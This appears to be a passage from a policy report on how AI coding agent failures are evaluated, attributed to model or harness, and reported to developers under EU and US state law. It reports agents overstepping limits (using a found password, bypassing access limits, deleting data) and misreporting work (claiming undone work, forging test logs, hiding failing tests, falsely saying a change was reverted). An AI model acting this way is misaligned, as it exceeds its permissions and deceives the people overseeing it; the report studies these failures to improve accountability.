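| Study | Gap between models in the same harness | Gap between harnesses with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 to 51 | 3 to 74 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 to 17 | 2 to 21 |
| Sun and colleagues | 17 | 5 and 7 |
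| Vats and Golev | 4 to 10 | 2 to 8 |

Part of the disagreement arises because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of things compared. Sun and colleagues list results for 14 models in OpenClaw but compare only five harnesses for GPT-5.5 and three for Opus 4.7. If models and harnesses varied by the same amount, following a bell curve, the gap among 14 models would still be about 1.5 times the gap among five harnesses and twice the gap among three. The observed ratios are 3.4 for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 for Opus 4.7, so the model still seems to matter more than the harness on this benchmark, though not by much for Opus 4.7.

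The size of the harness effect also depends on which pairings of model and harness are compared. In the same results, GPT-5.4 solved 20.5% of tasks in OpenClaw and 7.2% in Codex. The researchers' comparison leaves out this 13.3-point gap. Upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the score by 0.6 points in OpenClaw and 16.8 points in Codex. A setup problem in one pairing could be responsible, but a customer who bought that pairing would have the problem too.

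Some tasks also depend more on the harness than others. In the customer-service benchmark, Zhang and colleagues switched off the harnesses' own tools, so agents could act only through the simulated business's API. The harness gap was 4 to 11 points, depending on the model. On the long-input benchmark, where an agent has to keep track of far more information, the gap was 28 to 74 points.

The researchers also treated the harnesses differently. Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses nearly the same standing instructions, which removes one of the ways harnesses differ, while Zhang and colleagues kept each harness's own instructions. Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 of 5,040 planned runs because they ended abnormally or never finished, mainly due to infrastructure or harness problems. Excluding those runs makes sense for a study of agents' mistakes, but it probably makes unreliable harnesses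 look better than they are.

Finally, the smaller studies are too imprecise to rule out much. Vats and Golev ran each task once per pairing of model and harness, so a single task changes a score by two points. The largest gap they found between harnesses was eight points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18.

### Different failures behind the same pass rate

Two harnesses can have the same pass rate and still fail in different ways. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode and OpenHands both had pass rates of 50% with one model and 46% with the other. Across both models, 14 of the OpenHands failures happened because the agent accepted a plausible but wrong solution. OpenCode had no failures of this kind, but it ran out of time more often. This difference could matter more to the shop than the pass rate, since an agent that runs out of time at least doesn't deploy wrong discounts.

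Vats and Golev regard such patterns as properties of the harness because they recur with both models. The evidence is suggestive, but the patterns depend partly on the settings. OpenCode never ran out of turns because the experiment gave it no turn limit. The model also made a difference. Goose, the third harness, ran out of turns eight times with MiniMax M2.5 and once with Qwen 3.6 Plus. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. In four of the six pairings, the breakdown of failures shows one or two fewer solved tasks than the pass rate implies.

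Zhao and colleagues emphasise that in all 21 pairings, the most common cause of failure was that the agent misused information it already had, for example by acting on an assumption it hadn't checked. But this cause's share of failures varied with the harness. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 57% in OpenHands and 80% in Terminus2. The researchers' list of causes has no category for a harness that dropped or garbled information the model needed, so some failures that look like the model's mistakes may have started in the harness.

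### Overstepping instructions

Most of these results measure whether the agent completed its task, not whether it stayed within its instructions. An agent that uses a password it found in an unrelated file, as the PocketOS agent did, can still get full marks on a benchmark that checks only the final result. A customer therefore couldn't tell from a better pass rate whether another pairing would also have used the password.

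Two of the studies come closer to giving a rate of overstepping for each model and harness, but neither does. Among the 255 bugs that Chen and colleagues examined, 67 began with the model ignoring an instruction, and 54 of those were silent errors. They range from sub-agents that kept creating more sub-agents to a model that gave the wrong form of answer, so only some count as overstepping. Zhao and colleagues attribute 14.9% of failed runs to the agent ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement, but that figure would exclude any run that broke a rule and still passed.

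A swap test could measure how often an agent tries to use a password it finds to enter systems it has no permission to use. The investigator would leave a working password where the agent might find it, tell the agent which systems it may use, and record both what the model tries to do and what the harness allows. Recording only completed actions could lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose model A tries to use the password in 8% of runs in both harnesses. Harness 1 blocks none of these attempts, but harness 2 blocks most of them, so the model succeeds in only 3% of runs there. The completion rates of 8% and 3%, as in the invented table, would suggest that harness 1 caused the behavior, while the equal attempt rates would show that the model behaves the same way in both. A user choosing a product mainly needs the rate of completed actions, while the model's developer needs the rate of attempts.

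### Blaming the combination

Even when results depend this much on the pairing, the model or the harness may still be to blame for a failure. Vats and Golev argue that evaluations should compare pairs of harness and model instead of models alone, and Zhang and colleagues also recommend testing the two together. They're clearly right when the goal is to predict how an agent will perform. Neither MiniMax's average score nor Codex's would have predicted both 31% on software repair and 87% on long inputs.

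A swap test shows which change would have made a difference, but not whether the model or the harness was at fault. In one Gemini-CLI bug, the model wrote a description of a code change that contained backticks, punctuation marks that programmers often put around names. The harness passed the description to the command line, which treated the text between the backticks as a command and removed it. A model that never used backticks would have failed less often, so a swap test could point to the model, even though the description was valid and the harness should have handled it.

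The reverse also happens. A LangChain component asked a model to answer YES or NO, and the model replied with other wording. The maintainers changed the harness to accept answers such as "Not relevant (NO)". The model hadn't followed a clear instruction, but the easiest fix was still in the harness. Deciding which side was at fault in either case requires a standard for what each side should send and accept, and the swap test doesn't supply one.

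Blaming the combination also leaves open who should change something. In the invented table, the product company could cut the failure rate to 2% by no longer offering model A in harness 1, without knowing why the pairing failed. That would be sensible for the shop, but if the cause is a tendency in model A that only retraining can remove, the developer will see fewer failures to learn from after the switch.

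## Getting a report to the model's developer

If the product company responds to the wrong discounts by switching the shop to another model, the first model's developer may never hear about the problem unless somebody reports it. Developers rely on such reports even though they run a lot of automated monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services (Yan et al., 2025) in which 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than automated monitors. The share is probably much higher for failures that produce no error message.

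The shop would normally complain to the product company, because that's who it pays. The user has to think the problem is worth writing up, someone at the product company has to suspect the model, someone there has to pass the complaint on, and the developer's staff have to take it seriously. If each of these four steps stopped half the problems that reached it (an invented figure), about 6% would get through all four.

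### Seven routes for a complaint

The table compares the main routes. Much of it is inference from how these channels usually work, and a particular company may do better or worse.

| Route | Who reads it first | Does a trace or model version come with it? | Where it tends to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button in the product | The company that makes the product | Often the conversation; the version if the product records it | At the product company, if another firm trained the model |
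| Public issue tracker | The project's maintainers and other users | Rarely a trace; the version if the user includes it | In a long queue, or with a maintainer who sees only a harness bug |
| Product forum | Other users and sometimes support staff | Whatever the user pastes in | When someone suggests a workaround |
| Business support | A support agent or account manager | Both, if the customer has them and can share them privately | When the customer gets a refund or its data back |
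| Security disclosure program | Security staff | Usually steps to reproduce the flaw, and often a version | When staff decide that no attacker could use it |
| Social media | Anyone | Screenshots at best | When people lose interest |
| Incident database | Editors, or software that collects news stories | Sometimes a model name; almost never a trace | In the database |

The feedback button works best when one company makes both the product and the model. A thumbs-down in Claude Code goes straight to Anthropic, but one in another company's product goes to that company, even if the name "Claude" appears next to the button.

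The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, but incident databases are a poor way to reach a developer. The OECD entry on PocketOS correctly names Claude Opus 4.6 and Cursor. But it lists the industry as real estate, although PocketOS makes software for car rental firms, and its AI-generated summary states as fact that the agent misinterpreted a routine task. An engineer at Anthropic would learn which model to look at, but could be misled about the cause.

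### Official channels at the model developers

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Six explicitly describe a channel for outside reports, and eight explicitly mention a bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws. These counts cover only what the companies have published, so they may miss internal practices. They are also approximate, since the written summary for xAI describes bug bounties that the comparison table marks as ambiguous.

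Anthropic has an email address for safety issues and runs private bounty programs through the company HackerOne. OpenAI has a bug bounty and a platform for reporting incidents. Google has a rewards program for AI vulnerabilities, but Sidhu and colleagues found no general reporting channel in Google's framework.

Some bounty programs accept reports about model behavior. Anthropic's cover flaws in its models, and its policy mentions bounties for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. But none of the 11 summaries mentions payment for reports of ordinary mistakes. A program meant to find ways to attack a system would probably reject a report about rounded discounts, and the shop might not consider a slightly high bill a safety issue.

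The review covers developers of advanced models, so it leaves out companies like Cursor that mainly build products on other firms' models. Of the 11 developers, only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly describe what Sidhu and colleagues call downstream attribution. NVIDIA's version is watermarks that identify a model's output, while Microsoft's appears to be tools that help customers monitor their own agents. Neither would let a product company send a complaint to the developer.

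### Why a product company might not forward a complaint

A product company has some good reasons to pass complaints on. Only the developer can retrain the model, and a large customer may demand an explanation that the product company can't give.

A product company probably has more reasons to withhold a report than to send one. It first has to rule out a bug in its harness, which can take many test runs. Sharing the trace may require the customer's permission, and would let a developer that may be a competitor see the company's instructions to the model. Anthropic sells Claude Code to the same programmers who might buy Cursor, so a file of Cursor's failures would show Anthropic where a rival product is weak. Switching models may also solve the customer's problem the same afternoon, without a report.

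Fear of exposing secrets has discouraged reporting in other fields. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting attacks against agents, cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where worries about intellectual property led to under-reporting. AI product companies' incentives make it likely that they withhold complaints, but how often they do so is unknown. Neither this paper nor Sidhu and colleagues measure it.

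### What users write when they complain

Public issue trackers show users' complaints before a company has filtered them. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) began *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* with 19 AI coding systems, then dropped six agent frameworks whose trackers were mostly about interface bugs, local setup and similar problems. The remaining 13 projects, including Claude Code, had 16,586 issues. Three language models voted on which issues to keep, which left 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of those as safety failures. A safety failure here means unintended harm during ordinary work, with no attacker involved, so applying the wrong discount could count.

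Al Hasan and Biswas sorted the failures into 33 types, and one report can belong to several. The table shows the eight most common types and the one that best fits the shop.

| What the agent did | Reports | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Got around an access limit | 100 | 18.3% |
| Lost track of the workspace or of earlier instructions | 89 | 16.3% |
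| Claimed work it had not done | 86 | 15.7% |
| Forged evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| Presented flawed work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |
| Exposed passwords or other sensitive data | 44 | 8.0% |
| Hid an error or a failing test instead of fixing the cause | 13 | 2.4% |

The last row has only 13 reports. Perhaps agents seldom do this, or users seldom notice because a passing test gives them no reason to look. Al Hasan and Biswas also list "reward exploitation" as a contributing factor in 122 of the failures, meaning that the agent pursued a stand-in for success, such as a passing test. That suggests the problem is more common than the 13 reports imply. But their main example quotes an agent that admitted to "taking shortcuts by commenting out code". Like the PocketOS agent's apology, that admission is weak evidence of the cause.

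They rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical in severity. People are more likely to report a deleted project than an ugly line of code, so this doesn't mean that most agent failures are severe.

Some complaints arrive after the ordinary logs have been deleted. One user asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset, and the agent chose a database that cost $375 a month to hold 35 megabytes. The user discovered the cost six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Under a 30-day retention period, the developer would have deleted its copy of that session about five months earlier.

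The reports also rarely include the traces a developer needs, so Al Hasan and Biswas could make only a small attempt to separate model failures from harness failures. In a sample of 15 reports, they attributed nine to the model and six to the harness. The 95% confidence interval for the model's share is roughly 36% to 80%, and they describe the result as preliminary.

Reports don't consistently give the model version either. Complaints about agents losing track of their work fell from 22 in September 2025 to five in January 2026. Newer models that can handle longer conversations might explain the drop, but Al Hasan and Biswas couldn't check this without knowing which model each user had. For the same reason, a developer couldn't tell from such reports whether its new model had fixed the problem.

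Some users do write detailed reports. In one, the user names Claude Sonnet 4.5, the operating system and the date, and quotes the instruction "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The user identifies the configuration file that the agent changed anyway and gives the error message from the crash that followed a separate change. The agent also claimed to have undone its change to the file when it hadn't. An engineer could start work from this, but would still want the trace, which would show whether the agent ran a command to undo the change and misread the result, or never ran one. The two cases may need different fixes.

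### What to put in a report

Pustozerova and colleagues combined input from 23 experts from universities and companies into a list of what an agent incident report should contain. The experts contributed in their own areas and didn't vote, so the list doesn't show which items most of them consider essential. The list is for security incidents, though Pustozerova and colleagues think the parts that describe the agent could also be useful in reports of accidents.

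Their most useful idea is to record what the agent could do separately from what it did. A report should list the tools available to the agent, and then the tools it used, with the arguments and responses. It should do the same for autonomy. For instance, the shop's harness may normally require approval before a deployment, but the programmer might have switched that off for the day. The list also includes:

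- the messages between the user and the agent, and the model's reasoning
- the source and version of any outside data the agent read, and any changes to its stored memory
- the account whose permissions the agent used, and who gave it the task
- messages between sub-agents

Neither the shop nor any single company could supply most of this, so it makes more sense as a list of what the companies should be able to retrieve after a complaint. Pustozerova and colleagues include the authentication tokens that the agent used, but a working token would give anyone reading the report access to the account. A label that identifies the token should be enough.

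Sidhu and colleagues offer a form that suits people with less information. Reporters start with what they can reasonably find out and add the rest in follow-up reports under the same ID. Dates and damage estimates have boxes for "known", "estimated" and "unknown". The form also separates what the system did from suspected causes, which is worth doing in any complaint because a guess such as "the model cheated" could send it to the wrong team. A description such as "The agent rounded every discount down" stays true whatever the cause turns out to be.

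But the form has some gaps for agents. It requires a model version and has no "unknown" box, so someone whose product switches between models would have to guess. It has no field for a request ID, and its list of intended uses includes facial recognition and autonomous vehicles but not coding. The next table adapts the form to the shop, using the case in which the bookkeeper noticed the error after 45 days.

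| Item | What the shop could write | Who could fill the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Agent ran on October 1, 2026; error noticed on November 15 | Nobody needs to |
| Task | The programmer's exact request | Nobody needs to |
| Behavior | The agent changed the code to round every discount down to a whole percent | Nobody needs to |
| Impact | An estimate of how many customers overpaid, and by how much | The shop, from its orders |
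| Product and harness version | The product's name | Product company |
| Model version | Unknown | Product company |
| Request IDs | Any in the session file on the programmer's computer | Product company |
| A test to repeat | The code from before the edit, and 20 orders with correct prices | Nobody needs to |
| Suspected cause | Unknown | Product company and developer |

The repeatable test comes from the swap test in the previous section and appears in neither the experts' list nor the form. It may well be the most valuable item, because even with the log gone, Anthropic's engineers could run the task again and see how often the model rounds the discounts. The shop could also cut its code down to a small example with made-up products, which would avoid most of the confidentiality problem. Such an example can show that the model tends to round discounts, but not what happened on October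 1, so it would be much less useful in a dispute over who should pay.

### How three bugs looked like one complaint

A complaint that reaches the right company can still take weeks to produce a result. In early August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that this looked at first like normal variation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three separate infrastructure bugs.

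The timeline's dates come from Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), and from Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), which reproduces dates from an earlier update.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | A bug begins to affect a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 |
| August 26 | A second bug begins to affect some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 |
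| August 29 | The first bug starts to affect users more |
| September 4 | The first bug ends |
| September 5 | The second bug ends |
| September 12 | Anthropic says it has found the root causes and deployed mitigations |
| September 17 | Anthropic closes the incident and publishes its postmortem |

The first of the three Claude bugs lasted about 30 days. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. The article says one bug sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and a third made a system choose lower-quality responses too often.

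This helps explain why the complaints were hard to use. One user might see stray characters and another a careless answer, and both would post that Claude had got worse. Most requests worked normally, so other users could reply that they had seen no problem.

Standard tests can miss a fault like this. Suppose a bug affects 1% of requests and spoils half of those answers. A model that normally gets 80% on a test of 1,000 questions would lose less than half a point, while the random error in such a score is about 1.3 points. If the test runs on different servers from the ones customers use, it might not detect a routing fault at all. But a customer who sends 50 requests a day would have about a 40% chance of hitting the bug each day. Complaints can therefore be more sensitive than a benchmark to rare faults spread across many users.

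The developer then needs to see the affected conversations. A forum post gives an engineer a description and perhaps a screenshot. If company privacy rules stop staff from opening the conversation, they can't check what the model received or which server answered. Users who press the feedback button choose to share the conversation. Anyone who wants a diagnosis should therefore press the button as well as complain in public, and should note the time and any request ID.

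Users were right that quality had dropped, but they couldn't tell why, because a deliberate cut and a server fault would look the same from outside. In *Anthropic*, a post about the postmortem, Willison quotes the company's denial that it ever reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. A swap test that month, comparing Sonnet 4 with another company's model, could have led people to blame Sonnet 4 for a fault in the servers that ran it.

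### What companies tell other users

When a model misbehaves for one customer, its other users would like to know. Manifold Security has compiled a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. Only about seven of the incidents (12%) came with the exact model and version, and about 14 (24%) came with a full account of the root cause.

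Manifold sells security products for AI agents, including one that maps how agents depend on outside tools (SiliconANGLE, *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps*, 2026). It therefore benefits if customers believe that disclosure is poor. Its ledger also leaves out incidents that never became public, so the figures don't show how often companies disclose failures.

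Still, 70 days is much longer than a 30-day retention period. In at least half of these incidents, if a customer read the disclosure and wanted to check logs from the same date for the same behavior, logs kept for only 30 days would have been deleted at least 40 days earlier. Without the model version, the customer also might not know whether there was anything to check.

Companies can have good reasons to delay disclosure. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days is too long, but that the right delay depends on the type of incident and how long the company needs to fix the weakness. Jack Nelson, the security chief at Ivanti, suggested that companies may need to warn a product's users before they tell the public. He sees the CVE system, a public catalogue of security flaws, as an imperfect but decent example to follow. Leaving out the version after the company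 has fixed the problem seems harder to justify.

### Sending one report to everyone affected

Under a shared disclosure system, the shop wouldn't have to rely on the product company to forward its complaint. Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They want a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programs that accept more than security bugs, and legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. They also want shared infrastructure that sends each report to every company the flaw may affect, because the same flaw can appear in several companies' systems.

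An obvious objection to wider reporting, which Sidhu and colleagues note, is that it can burden both the people who write reports and those who receive them, especially if staff have to review each one. At ten minutes each, reading all 16,586 issues that Al Hasan and Biswas collected would take about 2,760 hours, while reading only the 789 that their software selected would take about 130. But they warn that their filter may under-represent poorly documented incidents. A short complaint from a shop that doesn't know which model it used could easily be one of these.

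Many reports would also be wrong. Human reviewers rejected 242 of the 789 selected issues, including setup errors and feature requests that users had presented as safety concerns. Some people might file false reports on purpose. Pustozerova and colleagues worry that someone could submit carefully designed reports and compare them with published totals to work out details of a competitor's incident. An attacker might cause an incident so that the victim has to disclose confidential information.

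Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports protect confidentiality by avoiding free text and using broad categories. This would make reports safer to share, but much less useful to an engineer. The shop's complaint might become "model issue, financial harm", which gives the developer nothing to test. It would probably be better to share a short description and the request IDs, and leave the full trace with whoever holds it until the developer asks for it. This is compatible with their proposal, which treats what evidence a company should keep separately from what it should disclose.

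They also point to European aviation, where the rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details and protect people from punishment for reporting. The example is encouraging, but coding traces are harder to anonymise than flight reports, because an account of a near miss can still be useful without the pilot's name, while a trace may be useless without the code.

Even with a shared system, somebody at the product company would have to look up which model the shop's session used before the report could go to the right developer.

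## Working out who is legally obliged to report, and to whom

The law doesn't require the product company to look up which model served the shop, or to pass the shop's complaint to that model's developer. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws on reporting AI incidents, but the reports go mainly to governments and are usually required only for harm far worse than a wrong bill. The table lists the main duties, including some that aren't yet in force.

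| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must anyone tell the model's developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | A firm that uses a high-risk system | A serious incident | Immediately | The product company first, then the authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The company that sells the high-risk system | A serious incident that the system probably caused | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | A national authority, or sometimes the EU's AI Office | No |
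| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The developer of a model with "systemic risk" | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No |
| California, SB 53 | A frontier developer | A critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | A frontier developer | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | DIGIT, a new state office | No |
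| Illinois, SB 315 | A frontier developer | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | No |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### High-risk systems in the EU

Under the AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is the company that puts it on the market under its own name, which for an agent is normally the product company. The "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system in its work, so the shop would be one. Chan and colleagues use "deployer" for the company that serves the system to users, so in a research paper the word can mean the product company rather than its customer.

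Articles 26, 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, which are either systems for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, or safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent falls into neither group. But under *Article 25* (European Commission), a firm that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A recruiter who sets up a general office agent to rank job applicants could take on those duties without realising it.

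According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer's duties start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and on August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties to these dates. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, says that late technical standards and slow preparations in member states had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

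Suppose an employer discovers on March 6, 2028 that its hiring agent has been rejecting women because of their sex. The discrimination would probably be a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition also covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

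Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must immediately tell the product company, and then the authorities. The Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). An employer that can't reach the product company must make the official report itself.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the product company must report as soon as it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the employer became aware. If the 15 days run from the employer's discovery, the last day would be March 21. The company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The likely cause only has to be the system as a whole, so the company can report before working out whether the model or the harness was responsible.

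The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. If the exact location is unknown, the draft guidance uses the deployer's business location, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

The company then has to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later efforts to find the cause. It can freeze its own harness, but it may have no control over changes to a model that another company runs behind an API. Requesting a dated version of the model would help, as long as the developer keeps that version available.

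Less serious problems should reach the product company too. Article 72 requires it to monitor its system after sale, under a plan included in its technical documentation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72*). Article 26 requires users to supply information for this monitoring where relevant, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Neither article requires the product company to send what it learns to the model's developer.

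A model developer might still learn of an incident indirectly. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, and the Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. If one company or group makes both the model and the high-risk system, the AI Office usually supervises the system as well. But Article 73 doesn't require officials to inform a model developer that is separate from the system's maker. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for market surveillance authorities.

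### What the EU requires of model developers

Article 55 applies directly to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The article has been in force since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Developers must "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya. The agent doesn't have to be a high-risk system, so a serious incident involving an ordinary coding agent could count.

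The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with Article 55. Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter deals with serious incidents. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

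Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

Under the Code, developers should also consider how they find out about incidents. They can check news reports, social media and incident databases, and tell product companies and users where to send information. Of these rules, this one comes closest to connecting the shop with the model's developer, but it doesn't oblige the shop or the product company to send any information.

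A product company can also complain to the European Commission if it thinks a model developer has broken the Act, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*. This might help a company whose supplier refuses to provide required documentation. The channel isn't for reporting bugs, since a model can give bad answers without its developer breaking the law.

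### California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws target companies that train the most advanced models. New York sets its threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. Buying an AI application doesn't make a firm a developer, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* adds that the law doesn't regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. So Cursor wouldn't have a duty to report just because it offers Claude in its product. A product company that also trains models would need to check whether the law covers it, because New York counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training.

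Lawyers' summaries sometimes confuse frontier developers with "large" frontier developers, which in New York are those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but only large ones must register and publish safety frameworks. For California, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says that large developers must report incidents, while Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that frontier developers must. Brookings is probably right, because the bill's digest, reproduced in Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*, describes a reporting channel for any frontier developer.

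Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the New York definitions. A "catastrophic risk" involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of several listed ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A "critical safety incident" also includes loss of control of a model that kills or injures even one person. Deleted data would not come close to meeting either definition unless it caused an extraordinary financial loss or contributed to physical harm.

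The PocketOS deletion would almost certainly not have been reportable. OpenAI's access to the Medicare portal probably wouldn't have been either, since nobody has reported a death or injury from it. After finding the activity, OpenAI took almost four weeks to tell the Australian government, longer than any of the three states would allow for a reportable incident.

In New York and California, the deadline for reporting an incident starts only after information about it reaches the developer. New York gives the developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that give it reason to believe so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). California gives it 15 days from discovery. Neither state's law requires a product company to give the developer that information.

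According to IRMI, New York requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. An official couldn't find the session involved from those items alone, though the state could presumably ask for more.

Other users may never see a report. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but Davis Wright Tremaine's list of recipients doesn't mention companies that use the same model. Secrecy may encourage developers to be frank about security weaknesses, but it also means a product company can't count on the state to warn it about a model it offers.

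In all three states, members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, so a product company or user can do so voluntarily. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* says the Illinois agency will set up a reporting channel for both developers and the public.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's and Illinois' take effect on January 1, 2027, although some Illinois duties, including independent audits, start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The maximum penalty in New York and Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that only the Attorney General can enforce Illinois' law. IRMI says New York's law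 gives private parties no right to sue, so the shop couldn't use it to claim its losses or demand records.

### What a contract can add

Even where no statute requires a report, the contract between the product company and the model developer may require one. For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the Act will require a written agreement with suppliers, and the July 2026 text specifically mentions suppliers of AI models. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the product company needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the purpose is to let companies that rely on other firms' components meet their own obligations.

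This requirement mainly helps the product company get information from the model developer. If the hiring agent's maker needs the model's version history to investigate why applicants were rejected, the agreement should help it get that history. Asking for it would also alert the developer to a problem, though the product company could ask without describing the incident. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts, and a clause on reporting failures to the developer would be a sensible addition.

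A coding agent that isn't high-risk gets no help from Article 25, so everything depends on the commercial terms. These differ between developers and change over time, and large customers often negotiate their own. An investigator should get the version that applied on the day of the failure and look for clauses like these:

- A security clause may require the product company to report stolen credentials or unauthorised access to its account. It might not cover an agent that deletes data with a valid password.
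- A usage policy may require human review or other precautions for risky tasks. Breaking it could give the developer grounds to suspend the account, but that isn't the same as a duty to report the failure.
- An indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's legal costs, often requires prompt notice of a claim. The developer might then hear only when a customer threatens to sue.
- A support clause may say what information the developer needs before it will investigate, but the product company usually decides whether to ask.

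Only a clause that mentions harmful model behavior, or incidents in general, clearly fills the gap. Even then, the user may not be able to enforce it, because the user usually isn't a party to the contract. The user can ask for a similar promise in its own contract with the product company, such as a promise to report any confirmed loss of data to the model developer and send the user a copy.

### One deleted customer database under every rule

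Suppose that on January 10, 2028, a coding agent deletes the customer records of a small kitchen-fitting firm in Ireland. The agent comes from a product company that uses another company's model through an API. The records contain the names, addresses and order histories of 3,000 people, and the firm has no usable backup. Nobody is hurt, but rebuilding the records costs €40,000.

In a hypothetical example for the American rules, the same thing happens to a firm in each of the three states, and the model is advanced enough for the rules to cover it.

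| Rule | Is a report required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | No | A coding agent used for ordinary programming isn't high-risk |
| Article 55 and the Code | Probably not | The loss may not be serious enough, and the developer may not know about it |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Nobody is hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Probably, by the firm | The accidental destruction of personal data is a data breach |
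| Product company's contract with the developer | Depends on the wording | A security clause might not cover a deletion with valid credentials |

The Article 55 result is the least certain. The firm has lost something valuable, but it's unclear whether the records count as property, or whether €40,000 would be serious harm. Freshfields' account of the draft guidance mentions purchase price as a measure, but a customer list that the firm built itself has no purchase price.

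The GDPR duty would apply whether a person, a script or an agent deleted the records. The firm would have 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify Ireland's Data Protection Commission, unless the loss was unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting Deployer Guide* points out that AI Act reporting doesn't replace this notification, so a firm with a high-risk system might have to make both reports. If the product company was handling the records on the firm's behalf, it would have to tell the firm about the breach without undue delay. But the GDPR doesn't require either of them to tell the company that trained the model.

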